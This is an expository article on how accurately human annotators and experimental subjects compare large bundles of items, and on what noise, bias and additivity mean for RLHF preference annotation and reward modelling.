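# How accurately people compare large bundles of items, and what this means for preference annotation

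## What a bundle comparison is and why anyone would ask for one

In a bundle comparison, a person judges which of two sets of things is better as a whole. Shoppers do this when they compare two baskets, and voters when they compare two party programmes. In AI development the sets contain outputs of AI systems, such as two chatbots' replies to the same list of prompts, and the person judging them is an annotator, someone a developer pays or simply asks to judge outputs. Developers usually ask annotators only which of two single replies is better. Many of these single judgements taken together can favour one set even when an annotator comparing the whole sets would choose the other.

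*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) gives an example in which models A and B answer the same three prompts. On a prompt that calls for medical advice, model B makes a critical error that model A avoids. On the other two, model B writes a little better, with cleaner spelling and more flair. The margins below are from the paper, in arbitrary units of value.

| Prompt | Better reply | Margin |
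|---|---|---|
| 1 (medical) | A | 100 |
| 2 | B | 0.2 |
| 3 | B | 0.2 |
| Votes, one per prompt | B, by 2 to 1 | |
| All three together | A | 99.6 |

Each reply here is an item, a thing with its own value. In other studies, the items are video clips, snacks or prices. One model's three replies make up a bundle, a set of items that the annotator judges as one option. The bundle size, n, is the number of items in each bundle, so here n is 3. A bundle's total value is what it is worth as a whole, and the total gap is the difference in total value between the two bundles. An item question is about single items, and a bundle question is about which bundle is better in total.

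Adding the margins to get 99.6 is legitimate only if value is additive, meaning that no item's worth depends on the other items in the bundle. This seems reasonable for three unrelated prompts, since the value of good spelling in one reply doesn't depend on what the model wrote about somebody's medication in another. It will seem less reasonable for some of the bundles below.

### From choices to scores

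Developers collect these judgements because nobody knows how to write a formula for what makes a reply good. After its initial training, a language model reproduces the patterns in its training text, including harmful ones. To steer it, developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, calls the dominant technique for this purpose. Annotators rank alternative outputs, a task called preference annotation. If several people ranked the same outputs, the developer merges their rankings. The developer then uses the rankings to train a reward model, a second model that gives any output a numerical score, and adjusts the language model to produce high-scoring outputs more often.

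An annotator only points at a reply, whereas the reward model has to put out a number, so the developer needs a rule that connects the two. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, starts from the assumption that each option has a hidden positive strength p, and that a judge prefers option i to option j with probability p_i / (p_i + p_j). Writing each strength as the exponential of a score r, which may be any number, gives

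$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i} + e^{r_j}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}}$$

If two options have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring option a 73% chance, and a lead of 3 gives it 95%. Only the difference enters the formula, so adding the same constant to every score changes nothing. One can also multiply the difference by a sensitivity factor, β, which is 1 in Lambert's version. A lower β describes a noisier annotator. With β at 0.5, a lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring option only a 62% chance.

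Training then adjusts the reward model to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each choice is minus the logarithm of the probability that the reward model assigned to it. This penalty is about 0.05 if the chosen reply scored 3 above the rejected one, and about 3.05 if it scored 3 below.

In the last step of RLHF, the developer aims for the language model with the highest expected reward summed over all the prompts. Gains on some prompts can therefore make up for a loss on another. The scores determine how large those gains must be, but no annotator ever stated this tradeoff.

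Whitfill and Slocum doubt that Bradley–Terry scores can bear this weight. Under the model, the size of an improvement shows up as the share of judgements in its favour. But compare a reply with the same reply plus one obvious spelling mistake, and then compare accurate health information with dangerously wrong advice. Practically everybody picks the better reply in both pairs, so both improvements get about the same difference in score. They add that a typical dataset holds a single comparison for any given pair of replies, which leaves no share to observe. (A reward model can pool similar pairs, which softens the second complaint and does nothing for the first.)

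### Bundle questions under other names

People have been answering bundle questions about AI systems since well before chatbots. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people two short video clips, each one to two seconds long, of an agent moving a simulated robot or playing an Atari game. People said which clip they preferred, or that the two were equally good, or that they could not compare them. The items are the steps inside the clip, each consisting of what the agent observed and what it did. The reward model scores every step, the scores within a clip add up, and the Bradley–Terry formula takes the two sums in place of two single scores:

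$$P(\text{clip 1} \succ \text{clip 2}) = \frac{e^{\sum r(\text{steps of clip 1})}}{e^{\sum r(\text{steps of clip 1})} + e^{\sum r(\text{steps of clip 2})}}$$

So the training procedure treats the value of a bundle as the sum of the values of its parts. Christiano and colleagues mention that earlier researchers had asked people to compare whole runs of an agent, which are much larger bundles.

*Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses this scheme. People compare two clips that share a start, a goal and a layout of obstacles, and the predicted reward of a clip again aggregates predictions for its steps. The paper notes that such comparisons constrain the ranking of the clips but do not determine the reward of any one step. For example, a clip with steps worth 3 and 1 has the same total as a clip with steps worth 1 and 3. Annotators also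 record reasons for their choices, which gives the reward model more to learn from.

With chatbots, the bundle is often a conversation. For *ACUTE-EVAL* (2019), annotators saw two complete chat logs side by side and chose between the models. *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (Smith, Hsu and colleagues, 2022) used both this kind of bundle question and an item question. For the item question, crowdworkers chatted with a bot and picked one of two candidate replies at every turn. For the bundle question, crowdworkers read two finished conversations with six turns per speaker and answered, in one version, "Who would you prefer to talk to for a long conversation?"

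Smith and colleagues argue for the second form partly because they think a conversation's quality is more than the sum of its parts. A bot may give a good reply each time and still repeat or contradict itself over the whole exchange. If it tells the same anecdote twice, for example, the second telling is worth less than the first.

University timetables raise the same difficulty. *Machine Learning-Powered Course Allocation* (Soumalias, Zamanlooy and colleagues, 2022) proposes asking students "Do you prefer course schedule A or B?", where each schedule is a bundle of courses. It builds on Course Match, a system in which each student enters a base value between 0 and 100 for every course, and an adjustment between −200 and 200 for any pair of courses that help or duplicate each other. The value of a schedule is the sum of its base values and the adjustments for the pairs it contains. For example,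 if two courses are worth 60 and 50 to a student, with an adjustment of −40 because they cover much of the same material, together they are worth 70 instead of 110. If a student leaves every adjustment at zero, value is additive.

Soumalias and colleagues give two reasons to ask people to choose between two schedules rather than say what a whole schedule is worth. Putting a number on a schedule is unnatural when no money changes hands, and choosing between two is known to take less mental effort.

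Search engineers show people two pages of results for one query and ask which page is better. Researchers on public spending ask people to compare budgets in a similar way. In *How Do People Evaluate Non-Ideal Budgets?* (2025), participants choose between two ways of dividing 100 points among several purposes, such as 55/35/10 and 20/15/65. Suppose a participant's ideal is 40/30/30. The first budget differs from that ideal by a total of 40 points and the second by 70, so the first looks better. But the first gives the third purpose only a third of its ideal amount, while the second gives every purpose at least half. A participant who cares most about the worst-served purpose would not be making a mistake by choosing the second.

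The largest bundles come from the most ordinary question in the field, which of two models is better. Each bundle contains one model's replies to every prompt anyone cares about. Whitfill and Slocum remark that it "may take a labeler weeks" to decide between GPT-4o and Grok 3, two general-purpose chatbots. For one experiment, they set up pairs of models that differ on only three prompts, which made it feasible to ask labelers directly which model they preferred.

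### What a designer learns from the answer

Go back to the three prompts, and suppose an annotator sees both bundles and picks A. Let d₁ be the margin by which A is better on the medical prompt, and d₂ and d₃ the margins by which B is better on the other two. If value is additive and the annotator has made no slip, the choice means that

$$d_1 > d_2 + d_3$$

Three separate votes would have established only that d₁, d₂ and d₃ are all above zero, which could be true even if the medical prompt hardly mattered. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no algorithm working from such votes alone can always find the preferred model. The bundle answer partly determines how much a medical error matters relative to a bit of polish, without the annotator having to name a number. Annotators still answer the familiar question "which is better", but their answer also gives information about *how much* better.

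A designer can then narrow down the rate by changing the bundles. The annotator compares the medical fix with ten slightly better-written replies, then with a hundred, and so on until they prefer the replies. If the margins are 100 for the fix and 0.2 for each reply, the switch should come just past 500 replies, since 500 × 0.2 = 100.

Bundles tend to get large because votes mislead most when a rare, serious failure sits among many small gains, and a bundle must be large to represent that situation. If a model fails badly on one prompt in 200, a random bundle of ten prompts will contain no such failure about 95% of the time, and the annotator will then judge the model on minor qualities such as spelling.

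### Bundle size and the number of options in a ranking

When annotators rank single replies, the bundle size is 1, however many replies they rank. Accounts of RLHF often mention that annotators judged several outputs at once, which can be mistaken for a bundle comparison. Lambert recounts that for InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 instruction-following model, annotators ranked between four and nine replies to the same prompt, a number researchers call K. A ranking of K replies contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so nine replies yield 36 comparisons for the reward model to learn from.

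Comparing what two models wrote for the same 50 prompts is a different task, with K = 2 and n = 50. Both numbers can also rise together, as when a student ranks four schedules of five courses each (K = 4, n = 5). Raising K gives the annotator more options to rank, while raising n makes each option harder to take in. We can therefore learn little about large bundles from a result about long rankings of single replies.

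### Whether the answer survives a larger bundle

The inequality above depends on the annotator picking the bundle with the higher total value. Annotators' accuracy is the share of comparisons in which they do so. With three prompts the task looks manageable, since there are six replies to read and one difference is much larger than the others. With 50 prompts there are 100 replies, with gains and losses scattered through them, and the annotator has to notice the differences, remember them, weigh each one properly and roughly estimate their sum.

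Psychologists and economists have asked people to judge sets of shapes, lists of numbers and prices, and groups of goods. Far fewer studies have asked people to judge large sets of AI replies. A designer who wants to use bundle questions therefore has to rely mostly on evidence from other tasks to work out whether annotators' answers stay reliable as the bundles grow.

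## Deciding what counts as a correct answer

Judging an annotator's accuracy requires knowing which bundle has the higher total value. The example with three prompts above gave the margins, but real replies come without them. Researchers instead check answers against totals that they set themselves, the annotator's own ratings of the items, the annotator's answer to the same question on another occasion, or rules of logic that any sensible set of answers should obey. The same annotator can do very well by one of these standards and poorly by another.

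### Totals the experimenter knows

If the items are numbers, prices or points that the experimenter later pays out in money, each bundle's total can be found by adding them up. The experimenter can choose the gap between the totals and knows how far off each wrong answer was. No other standard is this clean, which is one reason to take experiments with numbers and prices seriously even if one mainly cares about chatbots.

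In these experiments, each item comes with a set number of points, so participants only have to combine the values. An annotator comparing AI replies must first decide how much each item matters, such as how bad a medical error is. Annotators can make mistakes in valuing the items as well as in combining them, so they are probably less accurate than these experiments suggest.

### Noise and bias on the psychometric curve

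With known totals, one can plot how often people choose a bundle against how far ahead it is. This is the psychometric curve. Suppose people compare a left and a right bundle of points, and let D be the left total minus the right total. The share choosing left is near zero when D is very negative, near one when D is large, and rises in an S-shape between. The Bradley–Terry formula describes this curve if we add one term, b, for a sideways shift:

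$$P(\text{left}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta (D - b)}}$$

The sensitivity β sets how steep the curve is. Steepness is easier to interpret as a just noticeable difference, often defined as the gap at which someone with no shift picks the better bundle 75% of the time, halfway between guessing and certainty. In this formula it equals ln 3 / β, or about 1.1/β. Someone with no shift and a just noticeable difference of 10 points is right 75% of the time at a gap of 10, 90% at a gap of 20 and 63% at a gap of 5.

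Noise is error that varies randomly from one judgement to the next, and it makes the curve shallower. Bias is error in the same direction each time, and it shifts the whole curve sideways. If the bias b is 5, an annotator picks the left bundle half the time when it leads by 5 points, and only 45% of the time when it leads by 3. Collecting answers from a thousand people with the same bias doesn't help in the second case, because it makes a wrong majority more likely.

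An accuracy figure can also hide bias. A bias toward the right-hand bundle helps the annotator when that bundle is better, so at gaps of 10 points, with the better bundle equally often on each side, it lowers accuracy only from 75% to 74%. Detecting the bias requires estimating the whole curve, which takes more trials than estimating one percentage.

Changing the layout of options can make choices both noisier and more biased. In *Neuronal origins of reduced accuracy and biases in economic choices*, when two monkeys saw offers one after the other, their choice curves became shallower, which indicates noisier choices, and both leaned towards the second offer. Annotators who read one bundle and then the other might do the same, but a result from two monkeys isn't enough to assume so.

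A sideways shift in the curve isn't always an error. *The Laminar Organization of a Decision Circuit in Orbitofrontal Cortex* (2026) fits a similar formula to mice's choices between two juices, with separate terms for steepness, for a lean to one side, and for the ratio of quantities at which the mouse is indifferent. A mouse that treats one drop of the first juice as worth two drops of the second prefers the first juice. We can call a shift a bias only if we know where the curve should cross 50%, which is at a gap of zero for points but depends on what the chooser values for juices or replies.

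### Agreement with the annotator's own ratings

One way to define a correct answer is to use the annotator's own ratings. The annotator rates every item separately, the experimenter adds up the ratings, and a choice counts as correct if it goes to the bundle with the higher sum. This method allows for differences in taste and detects errors in combining items, such as overlooking or forgetting some of them. It can't detect a mistake that the annotator makes both when rating items and when comparing bundles. For example, if an annotator rates a confident but wrong medical reply 9 out of 10, and that rating gives its bundle the higher sum, choosing that bundle counts as correct.

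The ratings are also noisy. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for cases where one annotator had rated the same or nearly the same thing more than once. In PRISM, a dataset of ratings of chatbot replies, one person rated the same reply to "Hello" three times, with scores of 10, 50 and 100. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is from 0 to 100, 17% of the paired ratings of equivalent prompts differed by more than 30 points.

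To see how this affects measured accuracy, suppose an annotator picks the truly better bundle 90% of the time at every bundle size. The bundles' true totals always differ by 4 points, and each item rating has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1 point. Comparing two bundles of n items takes 2n ratings, so the error in the difference between their summed ratings has a standard deviation of √(2n) points. The table assumes that rating errors are unrelated to the annotator's errors in choosing bundles.

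| Items per bundle (n) | Standard deviation of the error in the rated gap | Chance that the ratings favour the better bundle | True accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 98% | 90% | 88% |
| 8 | 4 | 84% | 90% | 77% |
| 32 | 8 | 69% | 90% | 65% |

At n = 32, for example, the choice agrees with the ratings if both are right (0.69 × 0.90) or both are wrong (0.31 × 0.10), which happens 65% of the time. A researcher would report that the annotator's accuracy falls steeply as bundles grow, when only the answer key has become less accurate.

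This effect occurs only if the gap stays the same as n grows. If the bundles are filled at random, the typical gap also grows with √n, so the ratings favour the wrong bundle about as often at n = 32 as at n = 2. Measured accuracy is still lower than true accuracy, but rating errors no longer make it fall as n grows. Averaging four ratings per item halves the error, so at n = 32 the ratings would favour the better bundle 84% of the time instead of 69%, but each comparison would require 256 ratings.

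### Do the values of items add up?

Summing the ratings assumes that a bundle is worth the total of its items' separate values. In the preprint *Is the whole the sum of its parts?*, Cross, Webb and O'Doherty (2025) tested this with 14 people, using snacks, meals and small goods such as phone chargers and books. On each of three days, participants entered the most they would pay, up to $20, for each of 20 single items. They then did the same for all 210 possible pairs, including pairs of the same item. At the end, the experimenters picked one trial at random. If it was a bid, they drew a random price, and the participant bought at that price if the bid was at least as high. The bid affected whether the participant bought but not the price they paid, so their best strategy was to bid what the item or pair was really worth to them.

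Writing v₁ and v₂ for someone's bids on two single items, the fitted equation for the pair, in dollars, was

$$\text{bid for the pair} = 0.83 + 0.73\,v_1 + 0.73\,v_2$$

For two items worth $3 each, this gives $5.21, which is 13% below the sum. For two items worth $6 each it gives $9.59, or 20% below. (For very cheap items the equation puts the pair slightly above the sum.)

Some of this could be the same problem as with the ratings, because random error in the single bids flattens the slopes of such an equation even when value is perfectly additive. But random error mostly cancels in averages, and the average bid for a pair was also less than double the average for a single item. People bid an average of $3.34 for a single food and $5.96 for a pair of foods, 11% less than double. For the other goods, the averages were $3.30 and $4.92, 25% less than double. People always bid on the pairs last,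 so they may just have become stingier as the session went on.

If every bundle were worth 80% of its sum, the one with the higher sum would still be worth more. An uneven discount can change which bundle is worth more, and the discount in this experiment was uneven. Pairs of the same item had the lowest slopes, 0.61 for each copy, against about 0.75 for pairs of foods. For example, two copies of a $4 item sum to $8 and two different foods at $3.50 each sum to $7, but the equations that Cross and colleagues fitted to each kind of pair predict bids of $5.86 and $6.36. Judged by the summed ratings, someone who picks the two foods has made a mistake, even though they would pay more for them.

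Pastor-Bernier, Volkmann and colleagues (2020), in *Experimentally Revealed Stochastic Preferences for Multicomponent Choice Options*, used people's choices between whole bundles to find which ones they liked equally, without summing the values of the items. Their 24 participants chose between bundles of two milkshakes, one fatty and one sugary, and on about one trial in five a pump delivered the chosen amounts into the participant's mouth. In a typical series, one bundle held only 5 ml of the sugary shake, and the other held a fixed amount of the fatty shake plus one of seven amounts of the sugary shake between 0 and 5 ml. After six rounds of these seven choices, the experimenters fitted an S-shaped curve to the results and used its 50% point to find the mixed bundle that the participant liked as much as the 5 ml. Each participant made 504 choices, enough to draw three lines, each joining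 bundles that the participant liked equally.

The three lines were in the right order and never crossed for any participant, though the lines' margins of error overlapped for four people. For 18 of the 24 participants, the lines were clearly curved, meaning that moderate amounts of both shakes were worth as much as a larger amount of one. A fixed value per millilitre would have undervalued those mixtures. A few days later, the same people bid money for the bundles. They bid more for bundles on higher lines, and for all but three people, bids for bundles on the same line did not differ reliably.

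So people can weigh two components against each other in an orderly way, and a researcher can confirm this without assuming that values add. Satiety doesn't seem to have affected the result, since the choice shares held steady over the six rounds. But the conditions were favorable. Pastor-Bernier and colleagues note that the two shakes were close substitutes, and the study excluded anyone who valued one shake more than three times as highly as the other. In the medical example, one difference is worth 500 times another. The method also took 42 choices to find one point for a two-part bundle, which rules it out for bundles of 50 replies.

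### When a shortfall is a mistake

People who have eaten one sandwich want the next one less, and people who have tea have less use for coffee. Cross and colleagues think their participants may have treated most of the goods as substitutes in this way. If so, the lower bids for pairs were correct, and the sum was the wrong standard, as it would be for two courses that cover the same material.

Economists who use surveys to value environmental improvements have argued over how to tell such a preference from an error. In one survey about river and lake quality, Desvousges, Mathews and Train found that the amounts people would pay for four parts of a programme added up to about three times what people would pay for the whole. Whitehead (2017), in *A Comment on "An Adding Up Test on Contingent Valuations of River and Lake Quality"*, replies that theory predicts this result if the parts are substitutes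 and people value each part as though it were the only one. In a fair test, researchers ask one group what they would pay for part 1. They tell a second group that part 1 is already in place and that they have paid for it, then ask how much more they would pay for part 2. The two amounts should sum to what a third group would pay for both parts.

Whitehead also re-estimated the totals by other methods. In two of three estimates, the difference between the parts and the whole was no longer statistically significant, which he attributes mainly to poor data. So the threefold figure is weak evidence that the respondents made an error.

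Bateman, Munro and colleagues (1997) make a stronger case for error. They had people value vouchers for parts of a restaurant meal and for the whole meal, under rules that rewarded honest answers. The parts consistently added up to more than the whole, which they say the traditional explanations would not have predicted in this setting. Bundling can also push values up. In *Bundling Public with Private Goods*, Frackenpohl and Pönitzsch (2013) found that people would pay more for a private good combined with a contribution to a public good than for the two separately, but not when both goods were private.

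How to value a set of AI replies depends largely on whose benefit the annotator is judging. Snacks go to one person, who fills up, but replies to 50 unrelated prompts may go to 50 different users, and the last user needs a correct answer as much as the first. An annotator who tires of good replies and gives the last one less credit is making an error, though the same pattern would be reasonable in someone choosing snacks. Within a single conversation, giving a later reply less credit can be right, as with the anecdote told twice.

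### The same question twice

Asking the same person the same question again requires no totals and no ratings. If someone picks the better of two bundles with probability a, independently each time, the two answers agree with probability

$$a^2 + (1 - a)^2$$

An annotator who picks the correct bundle 90% of the time will give the same answer to a repeated pair 82% of the time, if the two answers are independent and all pairs are equally hard. In practice, 82% agreement means that accuracy is at most 90%, because agreement can go up without average accuracy improving. This happens if the annotator remembers the first answer, or if some pairs are very easy and others very hard. Bias raises agreement too, since an annotator who always picks the longer bundle agrees with themselves every time.

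An annotator who consistently misreads the question also goes unnoticed. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of one who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative". Disagreement may mean that there was no preference to be accurate about. Among 44 cases in PRISM where someone's scores for an identical reply differed by at least 15 points, they judged that 25 involved content, like the greeting, that gave nobody a reason to prefer a particular score. This is their own classification of a small sample.

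In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the annotators rated prompts about 13 points less harmful than the more consistent half did. Averaging over many annotators therefore doesn't cancel out the effect of inconsistency there, because including the less consistent half lowers the average harm rating.

### Obedience to logic

Some answers are wrong regardless of the annotator's tastes. If every reply in one bundle is better than its counterpart in the other, the annotator should prefer the first bundle, at least when the replies don't affect each other's value. And if someone prefers A to B and B to C, they shouldn't prefer C to A.

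Health researchers often include a pair of the first kind, called a dominance test, when they ask people to choose between options with several features. In *Is the value of a life or life-year saved context specific?*, 8 of 274 respondents chose the worse option. One of them picked the more expensive programme and explained that it "costs less", which looks more like carelessness than an unusual taste. In *Preferences for working in rural clinics among trainee health professionals in Uganda*, between 3% and 8% of each group of students failed the test. The researchers kept these students in the data because an answer that looks irrational may follow a legitimate rule that the test didn't allow for.

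Dominance tests are good at finding people who aren't paying attention, but they detect little else. *Treatment preferences of adults and adolescents with alopecia areata*, a study of patients with a disease that causes hair loss, reports that 96% of adolescents passed. Yet 32% of the adolescents chose mainly on one feature, whether the treatment would restore most or all of their scalp hair. They may have cared only about that, or they may have skipped the rest of the description. The dominance test can't distinguish the two, because a person who looks at only one feature will pass whenever the dominant option is better on that feature.

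An annotator who counts which bundle wins on more prompts, and ignores by how much, also passes every dominance test, even though bundle questions are meant to avoid this error. Checking for circular preferences sometimes reveals it. Suppose three bundles have items worth (5, 2, 1), (1, 3, 2) and (2, 1, 3). An annotator who counts wins prefers the second bundle to the first, the third to the second, and the first to the third, even though the first has the highest total. Two bundles can't form a circle, so a designer who wants to catch the error with only two has to include some pairs in which the bundle that wins on more prompts has the lower total, and loses on one prompt by so much that nobody would dispute which bundle is better.

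## Predicting how error grows with the number of items

Once designers have decided what counts as a correct answer, they can estimate, before collecting any annotations, how accuracy should change as bundles grow. The estimate depends on how far apart the two bundles' totals usually are and how much random error the annotator makes in perceiving them.

Suppose that item values have mean μ and standard deviation τ, and that two bundles each contain n randomly chosen items. Each bundle's value is the sum of its items' values. The annotator perceives each total with unbiased noise and picks the bundle whose total seems higher. From here on, accuracy figures are computed from assumed values unless the sentence names a study.

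### From two spreads to one accuracy

The variances of independent quantities add up. The total gap involves 2n items, so its standard deviation, S, is

$$S = \tau\sqrt{2n}$$

If τ is 1 point, S is 2 points for bundles of two items and 10 points for bundles of 50. The annotator perceives the true gap plus noise with standard deviation N. They choose the wrong bundle when the noise has the opposite sign from the true gap and is larger in magnitude.

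If the gap and the noise are both normally distributed, we can find the chance of this by measuring angles. Divide the gap by S and the noise by N, and plot each comparison as a point, with the rescaled gap running to the right and the rescaled noise running upwards. The cloud of points is perfectly round, so a point is equally likely to lie in any direction from the centre. Bundle A is truly better everywhere to the right of the vertical axis. The annotator picks A everywhere above the line on which the noise exactly cancels the gap, and this line slopes down to the right at an angle of arctan(S/N). The directions in which A is better and the annotator picks A therefore span 90° + arctan(S/N). The same goes for B. Adding the two and dividing by the full circle gives, with the angle now in radians,

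$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\frac{S}{N}$$

The formula can also be written as 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π, where ρ is the correlation between the true gap and the perceived gap. SAS's *Compute multivariate normal orthant probabilities* credits the result behind it to Sheppard in 1898. UBC's *Some hints for Problem 4, Assignment 4*, a handout for statistics students, derives that result using angles.

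Accuracy is 75% when the typical gap equals the typical noise, 85% when the gap is twice the noise, and 65% when it is half the noise. Reaching 95% requires a typical gap more than six times the noise, because randomly filled bundles are often nearly tied, and near ties are hard to judge.

These figures are averages over easy and hard pairs. For a pair with a known gap G, accuracy is Φ(G/N), where Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution below a point x standard deviations above its mean. An annotator with an average accuracy of 75% gets 98% of pairs right when the gap is twice S, 84% when it equals S, and 60% when it is a quarter of S.

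### Noise that enters with each item

In the simplest account of bundle noise, the annotator misjudges every item a little, independently, with a standard deviation of σ. The errors add up in the same way as the values do, so N = σ√(2n), and

$$\frac{S}{N} = \frac{\tau\sqrt{2n}}{\sigma\sqrt{2n}} = \frac{\tau}{\sigma}$$

The bundle size cancels, as it did for rating errors in randomly filled bundles. If τ = σ, accuracy is 75% for both single items and bundles of a hundred.

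Some experimental evidence supports noise of this kind. In *Computational Precision of Mental Inference as Critical Source of Human Choice Suboptimality*, Drugowitsch, Wyart and colleagues (2016) showed people between 2 and 16 tilted patterns, about three a second, and asked which of two or three overlapping "decks" the patterns came from. They compared the answers with those of an ideal chooser who adds up the evidence perfectly. The variance of people's errors grew roughly linearly with the number of patterns, so the standard deviation grew roughly with the square root of that number.

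The errors came mostly from interpreting and combining the patterns. In a second experiment, people sometimes had to judge only the last pattern, and they could reliably detect a tilt of about 2.4 degrees. Drugowitsch and colleagues would have had to assume a threshold of 21 degrees to explain the errors on whole sequences by poor eyesight alone. If annotators of AI replies are similar, a designer can't measure σ by asking about single items and then use it in the formula for bundles, because σ in a bundle includes the error added by combining items.

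Errors also cancel less when they are correlated, as Alvarez notes in *Representing multiple objects as an ensemble enhances visual cognition*. An impatient annotator, for instance, might mark down every long reply in one bundle, then feel differently an hour later. A weak shared error like this hardly matters for four items but causes most of the error for a hundred. With τ = σ = 1 and a correlation of just 0.1 between errors in the same bundle, accuracy falls from 75% at n = 1 to 68% at n = 16 and 61% at n = 64.

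The size of σ may also depend on the items. In *Human noise blindness drives suboptimal cognitive inference*, Herce Castañón, Moran and colleagues (2019) had people judge the average tilt of a group of striped patterns. They argue that combining items that disagree adds noise, which people don't take into account. If so, raising τ also raises σ, and more varied items help less than τ/σ would suggest if σ were constant.

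### Noise that grows with the total

People estimating how many dots are on a screen are off by a few when there are 20 and by many more when there are 200. Psychologists often describe this with Weber's law, under which the standard deviation of an estimate is a constant fraction of the quantity. Call that fraction w. Each bundle's total is about μn, so the noise in each perceived total is about wμn, and the noise in the gap is √2 times that:

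$$\frac{S}{N} = \frac{\tau\sqrt{2n}}{w\mu n\sqrt{2}} = \frac{\tau}{w\mu\sqrt{n}}$$

Bundle size no longer cancels, so accuracy falls as n grows. With τ = 1, μ = 5 and w = 0.1, accuracy is about 85% at n = 1, 75% at n = 4, 65% at n = 16 and 58% at n = 64. The mean value of an item also affects accuracy, although it has no effect on which bundle is better. Two bundles whose totals differ by 5 points are harder to tell apart when both are worth about 500 than when both are worth about 50.

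Quick judgements can be noisier than a w of 0.1 implies. In *Serial dependence in estimates of the monetary value of coins*, people saw between 8 and 32 coins for half a second, and the standard deviation of their estimates averaged 0.179 of the true number. With w at 0.18, accuracy at n = 16 would be 59% instead of 65%. An annotator with more time should do better.

*Sources of noise during accumulation of evidence* (Scott, Constantinople and colleagues, 2015) tested directly whether noise grows with √n or with n. In about 525,000 trials, seven rats watched flashes of light on the left and right, up to 15 on each side, and earned water by going to the side with more flashes. Scott and colleagues estimated the noise separately for each number of flashes, without assuming a rule for how it grows. The standard deviation of the noise grew roughly in proportion to the number of flashes, except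 at the very lowest numbers, and a straight line fitted the estimates better than a square-root curve.

The error in human estimates of number often grows faster than per-item noise would predict but more slowly than Weber's law would. In *Do estimates of numerosity really adhere to Weber's law?*, Testolin and McClelland (2020) reanalysed an older experiment in which people compared displays of dots. In their fit, the standard deviation grew as the number of dots to the power of 0.85, whereas per-item noise would give a power of 0.5 and Weber's law a power of 1. With the same noise at n = 1 as in the example above, a power of 0.85 gives accuracies of 78%, 71% and 64% at n = 4, 16 and 64, compared with 75%, 65% and 58% under Weber's law.

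Both kinds of noise can be present at once. Their variances add, so

$$\frac{S}{N} = \frac{\tau}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + w^2\mu^2 n}}$$

With σ = 1 and the other values as before, accuracy is 73% at n = 1, 70% at n = 4, 63% at n = 16 and 58% at n = 64. The proportional part of the error overtakes the per-item part at n = 4 and is the larger source of error in bigger bundles. Someone who tested only single items and bundles of four would see a drop of three or four points and might wrongly conclude that size hardly matters.

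What proportional noise would mean for chatbot replies is less clear. Flashes and coins have a natural zero, but nobody knows what would count as a reply of zero value, or what fifty decent replies are worth in total. An annotator who reads the two replies to each prompt side by side may never form the totals. They could instead keep a running tally of which side is ahead, and any value the two sides share would cancel out. Scott and colleagues compared these possibilities in the rats and found that models with two separate totals generally fitted better than models with one running difference, but a result from rats watching flashes doesn't show how people read pairs of replies.

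Noise can also grow with n because people can pay less attention to each item. Alvarez reports that when people judge the average size of a group of objects, their precision typically stays the same beyond four objects, even though averaging more measurements should improve it. He suggests that people may perceive each object less precisely when there are more of them, which would offset the gain. A constant error in the average is an error proportional to n in the total, so accuracy on random bundles would fall as n grows, with the term inside the arctangent shrinking as 1/√n, as under Weber's law. Unlike under Weber's law, accuracy would not depend on μ.

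### Items that never enter the judgement

Alvarez also discusses a simpler explanation for the constant precision, which is that people look at a few objects and ignore the rest. Suppose the annotator picks k of the n prompts at random, compares the replies to those prompts without any error, and disregards the others. The perceived gap is then one part of the true gap, and the correlation between the two is √(k/n), so

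$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\arcsin\sqrt{\frac{k}{n}}$$

How accuracy changes as bundles grow depends on k, the number of items the annotator uses. If they always use half of the items, accuracy is 75% at every size. If they always use four, it is 100% at n = 4, 67% at n = 16 and 58% at n = 64. An annotator who uses more items as n grows, but not in proportion, falls between these two cases. With k = √n, for example, accuracy is 75% at n = 4, 67% at n = 16 and 60% at n = 100.

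An annotator who reads ten of the hundred replies in each bundle still picks the better bundle three times in five, provided the bundles are filled at random with replies of similar importance. If the entire difference between two bundles lies in one bad reply, this annotator has a one in ten chance of reading it.

Experimenters often express a judge's precision as an effective sample, the number of items that would give the same precision if the judge used them perfectly and ignored the rest. An annotator who reads every item with some noise can have the same effective sample as one who reads a few items perfectly, so the number alone doesn't show that an annotator skipped items.

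Mabry (1988), in *A Detection Theory Analysis of Visual Display Performance*, flashed up to 16 numbers or gauges on a screen and asked whether the values came from the higher or lower of two distributions. With nine numbers in a row, shown for about a quarter of a second, Mabry estimated how strongly each position influenced the answers. The middle three numbers had the most influence, and the three at each end had little. When gauges replaced the numbers, many more positions had an influence, even though the gauges appeared for only half as long. Each experiment had only four participants, and annotators have much more than a quarter of a second to judge replies. But the contrast suggests that k depends on how quickly people can take in an item, and replies take far longer to read than numbers.

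### The noise that reward models usually assume

In all of these accounts, the noise grows with the bundle or the annotator misses part of it. The common form of the Bradley–Terry formula for pairs of clips, which *Human-Aligned Skill Discovery* (2025) uses, predicts fewer errors on long clips because its noise doesn't depend on the number of steps in each clip. Researchers make the same assumption when they simulate annotators. In *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026), simulated annotators add up the value of a clip's steps, sometimes giving later steps more weight, then choose with a fixed β. The simulation also flips a fixed share of the answers at random to represent slips.

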